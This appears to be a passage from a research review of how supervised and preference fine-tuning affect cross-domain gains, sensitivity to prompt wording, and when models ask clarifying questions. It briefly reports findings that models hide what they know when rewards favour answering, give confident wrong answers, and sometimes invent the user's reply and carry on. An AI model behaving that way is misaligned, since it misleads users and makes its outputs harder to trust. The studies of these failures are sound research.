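The gap between the training domain and another domain can widen even when a model improves on both, because only part of the gain may carry over. When KTO followed SFT on Llama, about 70% of the gain on Reddit carried over to news, but the gap still grew by 6.5 points. The gap grew more on Olmo, from 1.1 points after SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries to 20.9 points after DPO on Reddit preferences, even though DPO raised the news score from 40.4% to 66.9%.

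Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with a different algorithm, DAPO, and with a different starting model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

| Starting model and algorithm | Mathematics | Other domains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | +3.1 | −1.8 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO | +4.0 | −1.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.5 | +1.4 | 5.1 |

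Because the differences between the gains are similar, Hu and colleagues conclude that weak generalisation is inherent in this kind of training. But the Llama model showed a small but statistically significant improvement outside mathematics, while the DeepSeek model got worse. Someone choosing a model for work outside mathematics would care about that, but couldn't learn it from the difference between the gains.

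Preference tuning had opposite effects on the new-domain score in the two main experiments by Karouzos and colleagues. Each experiment covered ten cases, using five methods on two base models. Compared with SFT alone, preference tuning on Reddit summaries raised the news score in nine cases, though some gains were small, but preference tuning on engineering answers raised the cooking score in only two.

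One likely reason is that a good summary covers the main points and leaves out the rest, whether the original is a Reddit post or a news article. Good answers about engines and good answers about cooking may have less in common. Room for improvement could also matter, since Llama's base model won 16% of comparisons on news but 61% on cooking questions. Two pairs of domains aren't enough to separate these explanations, but the results for mathematics and code fit the first one better, because training helped most where the new tasks required similar reasoning.

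Developers can also improve performance in a new domain without collecting preferences there. When Karouzos and colleagues added news summaries to the SFT data and left the Reddit preferences unchanged, the news score after DPO rose from 58.1% to 68.5% for Llama and from 41.7% to 66.9% for Olmo. The order of training also mattered. Llama scored 56.4% on news after SFT on news and then on Reddit, but 35.2% after the same two stages in reverse order.

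## Sensitivity to wording before and after fine-tuning

Rewording a prompt should affect a model less than changing its domain, because "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" call for the same answer. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning makes models more sensitive to wording. One team found that chat models usually reacted more strongly to paraphrases than the base models they came from, while others found chat models steadier. Very little of the evidence separates the effects of preference tuning from those of the supervised stage before it.

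### An index based on probabilities

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, introduced a prompt sensitivity index that ignores whether answers are right. It starts from N prompts with the same intent, x₁ to x_N, and the model's response to each, y₁ to y_N. It then compares how probable each response is under the prompt that produced it and under the other prompts:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log(P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

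Dividing by Lⱼ, the number of tokens in response yⱼ, makes long and short responses comparable. A model's POSIX is the average of ψ over many sets of prompts. It is 0 if rewording a prompt never changes the probability of a response.

Suppose a model answers "B" to two wordings of a multiple-choice question, with a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.4 under the other. The probabilities differ by a factor of 2, so ψ is log 2, or about 0.69. Accuracy would not show this sensitivity, because the answer is the same both times. A model that gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence under every wording has a ψ of 0.

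The team used 60 variants of each prompt. Twenty had spelling errors, such as missing or swapped letters, 20 used different templates (the layout and labels around the question), and 20 were paraphrases written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows POSIX for four base models and their chat versions (base → chat) on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset.

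| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

The chat version was more sensitive to paraphrases in seven of the eight comparisons, and to spelling errors also in seven. It was more sensitive to templates in only one.

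Narrowing could produce some of the increase on open-ended requests without making the answers worse. Suppose a base model begins its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time, and a paraphrase reverses the two figures. If the model gives the more likely word each time, ψ is 0.41. If a fine-tuned model does the same but its figures are 95% and 5%, ψ is 2.94. Both models switched between two equally good openings, but the fine-tuned model gave its chosen word a higher probability each time. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that responses with the same meaning can have very different probabilities.

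To study SFT without preference tuning, the team trained the Llama 2 and Mistral base models on FLAN, a large collection of instructions with answers. The released chat versions were less sensitive than the FLAN versions in 8 of 12 comparisons. This is weak evidence for preference tuning, because the chat models also learned from different instruction data and some of the exceptions are large. On MMLU templates, Llama 2's sensitivity was 0.23 after FLAN training and 0.81 in the chat version. The team attributes this gap to FLAN's many multiple-choice questions, which are written in many templates.

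### Steadier answers and more wrong ones

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that fine-tuning made models less sensitive to wording. The models, which are now old, were ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ending with GPT-4, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The team tested them on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data, with 15 natural phrasings of each task. They classed responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, which included both refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

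Fine-tuned models generally varied less across phrasings than base models, both in how often they were correct and in how often they avoided answering. The difference was large for GPT and smaller for LLaMA. The fine-tuned models still varied on some questions, both easy and hard. Some base models could do easy tasks only with certain phrasings.

The GPT models differ in much more than fine-tuning, so nine matched pairs with the same pretraining give cleaner evidence. Six are BLOOM pairs, whose fine-tuned versions had only supervised training on many tasks. The other three are Llama 2 pairs, whose fine-tuned versions were trained with RLHF, so only these three give evidence about preference tuning.

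The study is better known for finding that larger and more heavily fine-tuned models gave more correct answers but also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Suppose a base model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while its fine-tuned version gets 40 right, avoids 5 and gets 55 wrong. Accuracy doubles, but the share of failures that are wrong answers rather than avoidances rises from 30 in 80 (38%) to 55 in 60 (92%).

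Much of the base models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than caution. Fine-tuning taught them to respond to the question. Still, a garbled reply is easy to recognise as a failure, whereas people in the study often accepted plausible wrong answers as correct.

### Training on a single instruction

Companies often fine-tune a chat model further for one job, using the same instruction throughout. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) tests whether this leaves the model dependent on that instruction. The job was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on one instruction at a time, then tested them on ten others with the same meaning. Models were scored with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are ranked nearer the top. The table shows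 the standard deviation of this score across the ten instructions.

| Model size | Before SFT | After SFT on a short instruction | After SFT on a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 (−71%) | 0.0299 (−67%) |
| 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 (−57%) | 0.0152 (−54%) |
| 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 (−31%) | 0.0189 (+50%) |

SFT helped the smallest model most on the instructions it had handled worst. Before training, the model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the instruction. After training on the short instruction, the range was 0.48 to 0.55.

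At 8B, neither change was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the two training instructions was. The detailed instruction defined relevance strictly. After training on it, the 8B model's average score rose, but its score on a much plainer instruction, which asked whether the passage answered the query, fell from 0.702 to 0.690. That would fit the model having become specialized to its training instruction. The pattern isn't general, since Gemma 2 9B showed a difference in the same direction, but not a reliable one, and Mistral 7B didn't show the pattern.

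Choi also had the 8B model judge whether products matched a search, and scored it both by the label it wrote and by whichever label, "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", it gave the higher probability. Using the written labels, the standard deviation of accuracy rose after SFT from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. Using the probabilities, it changed from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Average accuracy was almost the same under both methods, and the model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so formatting errors can't explain the disagreement. These standard deviations are all below two percentage points, small enough that the choice of scoring method can determine whether fine-tuning seems to help or harm.

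The study did not test preference tuning. Its starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the cuts of 54–71% show the effect of training a small chat model further on one task, not the effect of turning the base model into a chat model.

### Changing what supervised fine-tuning rewards

During ordinary SFT, the model reads the prompt but learns only to predict the answer. The team behind POSIX wondered whether this makes models overfit to patterns in the answers. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, therefore gave prompt tokens a weight λ_p and answer tokens a weight λ_r:

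loss = −(λ_p · Σ log P(prompt tokens) + λ_r · Σ log P(answer tokens)) / n

Here n is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Ordinary SFT sets λ_p to 0 and λ_r to 1. The team fine-tuned 525 models, one for each combination of 35 weight settings, five base models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and three datasets, then computed POSIX on reworded Alpaca prompts.

Ordinary SFT produced the least sensitive model in only 1 of the 15 pairings of base model and dataset, but this is weak evidence against it, because 35 combinations were compared and any one of them would be expected to rank first in fewer than one of the 15 by chance. Lowering the weight on answers consistently made models less sensitive. Ordinary SFT often left a model more sensitive than its base model, as it did with Llama 3 8B on all three datasets. One of those datasets was a version of Alpaca, so some models had trained on prompts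 much like the test prompts, but the increase also appeared with the other two.

These results suggest that SFT does not automatically make a model less sensitive to wording, and that part of the sensitivity arises during SFT, which uses no reward. A moderate weight on answers gave the best balance between low sensitivity and benchmark performance, so developers may be able to reduce sensitivity without adding paraphrases to the training data.

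The team also trained all 525 models further with DPO. With the best weights, average benchmark performance after DPO was about 8% higher in relative terms than with ordinary SFT. The main comparison after DPO measures performance but not sensitivity to wording, so it doesn't show whether preference tuning removed the extra sensitivity or added to it.

### Where sensitivity arises inside a model

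As a language model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, followed these states for pairs of prompts with the same meaning. If h₀ and h₁ are the two states at some layer and y is the correct next token, then to a first approximation

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

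The first factor on the right is the size of the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the hidden state changes slightly. The second is the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. If either factor is close to zero, the model must give the correct token nearly the same probability on both prompts.

Liu and Chu found that language models' representations of prompts with the same meaning moved apart as they passed through the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. In an image classifier trained for comparison, representations of pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that the language models don't group equivalent prompts together, and so have to learn how to respond to each one separately.

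The inequality gives only an upper limit on how much the outputs differ, so they can be similar even when the distance is large. The distance also depends on the overall size of the hidden states, which may grow from layer to layer. As a more direct test, Liu and Chu set the distance to zero at a chosen layer and found that sensitivity fell. This supports their account, although some reduction was to be expected because the later layers received more similar inputs.

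In Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors changed the hidden states most, followed by stray punctuation, spacing and capitals, and then by synonyms. This is probably because a typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Romanou and colleagues found the same order in Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy fell far more with typing errors than with paraphrases. But Liu and Chu only tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, and didn't compare any model before and after fine-tuning.

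Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, did compare base models with chat models, among 50 open models in all. They measured how combinations of words affect the log-odds of the correct answer. For the words "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand", the interaction is

v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

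where v is the log-odds when the model sees the sentence with the other words masked. A large value means that the pair contributes something the separate words don't, in this case the meaning "beginner".

In one example, a model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made it switch from the correct option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), while the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Many interactions also changed considerably when the answer stayed the same, so an unchanged answer doesn't imply the model reached it the same way.

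By this measure, almost all the chat models were less sensitive than their base models, and the result held for paraphrases and open-ended tasks. Larger models were also less sensitive. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, were more sensitive, perhaps because a small change in the prompt can change which parts are used. Fine-tuning mainly stabilized interactions between a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable before fine-tuning, and their stability changed little. If this holds more widely, fine-tuned models should remain sensitive to wording on questions whose answers depend on combining many details.

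### Frontier and reasoning models

Tests of newer models mostly find that wording has small effects. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert tutor with a method to follow, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for wording to matter. Two small models scored 57–63% and also showed no significant differences between prompts, but their results varied too much for Ku to rule out differences of 2 points.

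Ku's results also show that a small test can be misleading. On a separate set of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53% with the plainest prompt and 70% when told to give only a letter. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7% with the same two prompts.

These prompts changed only the instructions around each question. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded the questions themselves, which were dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. Across 262 prompts and four models, the paraphrases did not reliably change how often a model put the dog or its equivalent first. The paper limits this conclusion to the paraphrases it tested. Because the result is about overall frequency, changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

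Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, checked individual answers, though with only ten pairs of moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and three other models gave the same verdict on both dilemmas in nine or ten of the pairs. Turning on written reasoning did not make the models more consistent in this test. For Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 the count fell from ten to nine, but a difference of one pair is too small to suggest that reasoning does harm. In *ReasonIF* (2025), switching between two wordings made no difference to how well three reasoning models followed instructions about how to reason.

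Other results are less uniform. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse information they have stored about a user. On paraphrased versions of 50 test cases, the failure rate for one kind of misuse fell from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet but rose from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of only four cases. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models keep to a position when challenged, and found only moderate agreement across paraphrases for all four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B. A slight change of wording may be enough to make a model give way when it is already close to doing so, but is less likely to change its answer to an easy exam question.

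Most of these models date from 2025 or early 2026. None of the tests includes the base models they were trained from, so the results can't show whether their steadiness across wordings comes from size, pretraining or fine-tuning.

### Why the results conflict

The results conflict most for paraphrases, where POSIX rises after fine-tuning and the interaction measure falls. This may be largely because the two measures treat confidence differently. If fine-tuning only made a model more confident, doubling the log-odds of every answer, the interaction measure would stay the same, because Qin and colleagues rescale the interactions within each prompt before comparing them. POSIX would usually rise, because it uses the probabilities directly. Accuracy-based measures have a different weakness, the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues identified.

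The kind of rewording matters because SFT teaches some kinds of consistency more directly than others. A new template can fail to show a base model what kind of reply is expected, and much of what a model learns from SFT is how to recognise a request. An example in the prompt supplies similar information. Adding one worked example reduced POSIX on MMLU paraphrases from 0.16 to 0.035 for the Llama 2 base model, but only from 0.135 to 0.064 for the chat model, leaving the base model less sensitive than the chat model. A comparison that gives both models a bare question may therefore measure how well the base model understood the task as much as how it reacts to wording.

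Model size affects how much training can reduce sensitivity. Choi's 8B model started with about a seventh of the sensitivity of the 1.7B model, so training had less to remove. But larger models aren't less sensitive by every measure. On MMLU, the 7B OLMo had a higher POSIX, meaning greater sensitivity, than the 1B version.

The studies also examine different stages of training. Qin and colleagues credit SFT with making chat models steadier, but many released chat models have also had preference tuning. The loss study measured sensitivity after SFT from a base model, and Choi measured the effect of more SFT on a chat model. None of these studies tests preference tuning directly by giving the same paraphrases to one model just before and just after that stage. For reinforcement learning, Choi cites Aissi and colleagues (2025), who studied language models that act in interactive environments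 and found that adapting a model to one prompt could make it worse with other formulations of the same task. As with Choi's 8B model, the risk seems to come from training on a single wording, which can happen with or without a reward.

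## Ambiguous requests and the choice between answering and asking

An ambiguous request can be read in two different ways. The model can guess which reading the user meant, answer both or ask. Whether reward-based fine-tuning favours guessing depends largely on whether the reward covers a single reply or the conversation that follows it.

### Scoring one reply at a time

Suppose 70% of the people who send a certain request mean reading A and 30% mean reading B. Raters score a single reply, giving it 1 if it answers the question they had in mind and 0 if it doesn't. They give a clarifying question 0.5, because it is sensible but hasn't answered anything yet. A model that always answers for reading A averages 0.7 and a model that always asks averages 0.5, so training on these scores teaches the model to guess.

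If the reward is based on the whole conversation, the model can ask which reading is right and earn the full 1 after the user replies. With 0.1 deducted for the burden of the extra turn on the user, asking is worth 0.9, more than guessing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines the value of asking in the same way, as the expected reward of acting on the user's answer minus the burden of the question and the answer.

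How much the two methods disagree depends on p, the share of users who mean the more common reading. Guessing that reading earns an average reward of p. With only two readings, p is at least 0.5, so scoring single replies never favours asking. Scoring whole conversations favours asking whenever p is below 0.9. At p = 0.95, guessing is better under both methods, since a question would bother 19 of every 20 users to help one.

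Comparing pairs of replies has a similar effect. If the model guesses A, a rater who means A will probably prefer that answer to a clarifying question, and a rater who means B will prefer the clarifying question, so the guess wins 70% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives the guess a reward about 0.85 higher. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal model then multiplies the ratio of guesses to clarifying questions by about 4,800.

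All this assumes that raters undervalue questions. If they gave a good question 0.8, even single-reply scoring would favour asking in the first example. Some evidence suggests that reward models penalise hesitation. All those tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored direct wrong answers higher than wrong answers that expressed uncertainty.

### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that chatbots seldom ask because annotators label single replies. They instead have each annotator reply to the model's question, see the answer that follows, and then judge which response served them better. In the example above, a question that leads everyone to the right answer would beat a guess that satisfies 70%. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask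 needlessly.

The team tested this on short factual questions, with language models playing the users. They used SFT to teach three base models both to answer and to ask, then applied DPO with the delayed labels. The table shows the effect of DPO. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the model's answers match the answers different users wanted.

| Base model | Asked, before → after DPO | F1, before → after DPO |
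|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% → 56% | 21.3 → 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% → 57% | 28.2 → 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 43% → 61% | 20.3 → 24.6 |

Preference tuning can therefore make a model ask more questions, but it did less to teach the model when to ask. Llama 2's decisions about when to ask matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. The model was somewhat better at recognising when a direct answer was enough, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choice.

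Zhang and colleagues also trained models that always ask, and compared two ways of ranking their candidate questions. Ranking by a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons changed F1 by between −0.6 and +2.4 points, while ranking by whether the questions led to the right answers raised it by 5.0 to 6.9 points. So an ordinary reward model seems to be poor at recognising useful questions. But this experiment ranked questions only against other questions, so it doesn't test the original suspicion that single-reply labels make models answer instead of asking.

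The simulated users may also have been too helpful. GPT-4 played them in the tests and knew which answer each user wanted. The team discarded any reply that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have given hints. Asking improved results even on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2.

### What ordinary preference tuning does to questions

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied preference tuning that wasn't designed to encourage questions. They measured grounding, the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other, by counting clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took human conversations about emotional support, English lessons and charity donations, and each time the supporter, teacher or fundraiser spoke, they had a language model write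 the message instead.

Human teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for it in 3.1% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

To look for the cause, the team trained Mistral 7B and saved ten checkpoints during SFT and ten during DPO. They measured how often each checkpoint used the three kinds of message at the same points as the human supporter, corrected for chance. Agreement showed no trend during SFT but fell for all three kinds during DPO. For clarifying questions, the correlation between agreement and the amount of DPO training was −0.78.

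Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to showing that ordinary preference tuning makes models worse at asking, but its evidence is weak. The DPO model asked for clarification slightly more often than the SFT model, in 0.93% of messages against 0.47%. Its agreement with people was 9.8, against 12.4 for the SFT model, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and the margins of error were larger than the scores. Follow-up questions did drop from 20.0% to 16.0%, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. A model that disagrees with one human supporter isn't necessarily wrong, either, since two people agreed with each other on clarifying questions at a score of only 48.

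Shaikh and colleagues found a possible explanation in the DPO data, where 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. This count includes every kind of question. The preferences were also synthetic, but the team saw similar changes in Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. Averaged over the three kinds of message, agreement was 39% lower after PPO and 42.5% lower after DPO, while frequency fell by only 7% and 12%.

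Telling a model to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. With a prompt that encouraged questions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its emotional support messages, up from 10.8%, compared with 27.9% for human supporters. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but their timing matched the human supporters' no better than chance.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Three further studies tested only finished models, so they show how often models ask but not whether rewards are the reason.

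In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie gave ten models 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. The models answered the questions and, in a separate test, classified each one as ambiguous or not. The table shows results for six of the models when given no reference text.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked when answering ambiguous questions |
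|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

The values in the last column are much smaller than those in the first, and the paper's title refers to this gap. But the middle column weakens the claim that the models recognised the ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous nearly as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its judgements barely distinguished the two. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with differences of about 24 points between the two rates. The judging prompt may have encouraged the models to call questions ambiguous, because it listed the ways in which a question can be ambiguous and asked for the possible interpretations.

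Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions dropped from 2.3% to 0.3%. Passages also lowered the share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o recognised as ambiguous, from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat supporting text as a sign that a question can be answered.

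The low asking rates don't include replies that gave an answer for each reading, which is also a good response. The scoring counted these replies as answers, not as a sign that the model had noticed the ambiguity. The model that classified the replies was also inconsistent. By its labels, GPT-4.1 almost always answered, never refused and almost never asked, so nearly all of its replies should have counted as answers alone, but only 91.7% did. Even if all the others contained a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than 9% of the time.

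Su and Cardie argue that rewards teach models to hide what they know when revealing it doesn't earn a high score. Their results are compatible with that, but also with models simply following the prompt, which told them to answer.

### Removing the subject of a question

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) made the missing information easier to notice. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions. The table shows the outcomes as a percentage of all prompts.

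| Outcome | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The five models asked for clarification on 31.7% to 35.9% of the shortened questions. The error rate among the questions they did answer rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but wrong answers made up a slightly smaller share of all prompts than before because the models answered fewer questions.

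The models might have chosen to answer harder questions in one version than the other, so the team also looked at the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of these, the model was right when the question included its subject and wrong when it didn't. The reverse happened in 20. Removing the subject therefore made answers worse, though some shortened questions still gave strong clues.

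Users would have had little warning. The models hedged, for instance with "I think", in 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones. This difference could be due to chance. The models named the subject they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 5.7% of their attempted answers to shortened questions.

The study's two human raters agreed closely on which replies were correct, but both marked requests for clarification as answers, usually wrong ones. The team noticed this before the final analysis and relabelled 238 replies to shortened questions. This relabelling accounts for essentially all of the 33.7%. Hua and colleagues found the same weakness in automatic scoring. If such marks were used as rewards, they would discourage models from asking, as Olmo's mathematics training does.

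Models asked far more often here than in the tests by Su and Cardie, where the highest rate on ambiguous questions was 4.9%. The models differ, but so do the questions. "This chief" plainly refers to someone the user hasn't named, whereas a question such as who played Annie looks complete until one remembers that there are several films. Models may be fairly willing to ask about a visible gap and still overlook a hidden one. Because Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer accurately and concisely, and used the lowest available reasoning settings, the rate might be higher in other conditions. (Questions that have no answer at all raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

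### Asking too much and too little on long tasks

On a task with dozens or hundreds of steps, a wrong assumption can waste hours of work, but every question interrupts someone. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced 285 incomplete versions of tasks in office work, software repair and the use of online tools. A language model found details that could be removed from the instructions, such as a deadline, a file location or which team should receive a report. The researchers then ran agents on the incomplete tasks to see whether the missing details mattered. On some tasks the agents always failed, on some their results varied, and on others they worked out what was missing themselves.

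The table shows results for 100 tool-use tasks with missing details. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In the version with questions, agents could ask a simulated user who knew the missing details.

| Model | Success without questions | Success with questions | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% |
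| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% |

With complete instructions, these models succeeded on 87–100% of the original tasks. The team chose half the incomplete versions because agents failed without the missing detail, so part of the drop is by design. The recovery is more informative, as it shows that all five models could use a user's answers.

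GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every attempt, although agents didn't need the missing detail on 20 of the 100 tasks. Its success rate rose less than half as much per question as the other models'. A model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The judge found too little clarification in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts and 21% of GPT-5.2's, so a model can ask unnecessary questions and still miss a necessary one.

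Frequent asking helped more clearly in software repair. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts there, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11%, and its success rate stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, though it had asked in half its attempts at the tool-use tasks. How often a model asks in one domain is therefore a poor guide to how often it will ask in another.

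Agents also adjusted how often they asked questions when told how available the user was. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting there waiting to help or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a failure. The model asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Average progress on the tasks was 39.3% without questions, 64.9% with the waiting user and 56.0% with the busy one. An instruction can thus correct some over-asking and under-asking, at least in a model that already asks fairly selectively.

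### Rewards for when and how to ask

Developers can also reward questions directly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a training method called CIGAsk and compare models before and after using it. In one example, a user asks about the "operating loss carryforward amount" in a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019, but doesn't mention a year. The model has to notice that the year is missing and ask for it. When asked "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeated the request, but when asked "Which period are you asking about?", the user gave the year.

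CIGAsk training starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 1,300 example conversations. The model then has five conversations for each prompt, with GPT-4o playing a user who knows the intended question, and reinforcement learning favours the conversations that score best. The final answer earns a reward of up to 1, depending on how many words it shares with the correct answer. CIGAsk adds a reward for how the model asks clarifying questions and another for when it asks them.

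The reward for how to ask measures whether the user's reply was useful. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply in the conversation and again without it. The information gain is

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

The method limits this gain in the correct answer's log probability to between −0.5 and 2.0, then multiplies it by 0.3 to get the question's reward. Suppose the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39, so the reward is about 0.42. If the question is vague and the reply leaves the probability at 0.2, the reward is zero.

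The reward for when to ask depends on whether the dataset labels the prompt as ambiguous:

| Prompt | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If the model's guess has a 70% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, answering immediately now earns an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Asking first and then answering correctly earns 1.3, not counting any reward for the quality of the question.

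Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on financial questions and removed each reward in turn. F1 here measures the accuracy of the final answers, from 0 to 100.

| Training | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer reward and how to ask | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
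| Answer reward and when to ask | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The second row is the most surprising. By the reasoning of the worked example, that model should have learned to ask, because its reward covered the whole conversation and didn't penalize questions. It rarely asked, probably because the SFT model almost never did, which left reinforcement learning with few questions to reinforce. In the simplified theory of Shang and colleagues, too, training only weakly reinforces a rare response, even when its reward is high. Scoring whole conversations may therefore be necessary but not enough to teach a model to ask.

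The reward for when to ask had by far the largest effect on how often the model asked. Without it, roughly twice as many questions also failed, often because the model wrote the user's reply itself and carried on. When the model in training scored its own questions, instead of a frozen copy scoring them, F1 fell to 60.7 and the model asked on only 23.3% of ambiguous prompts.

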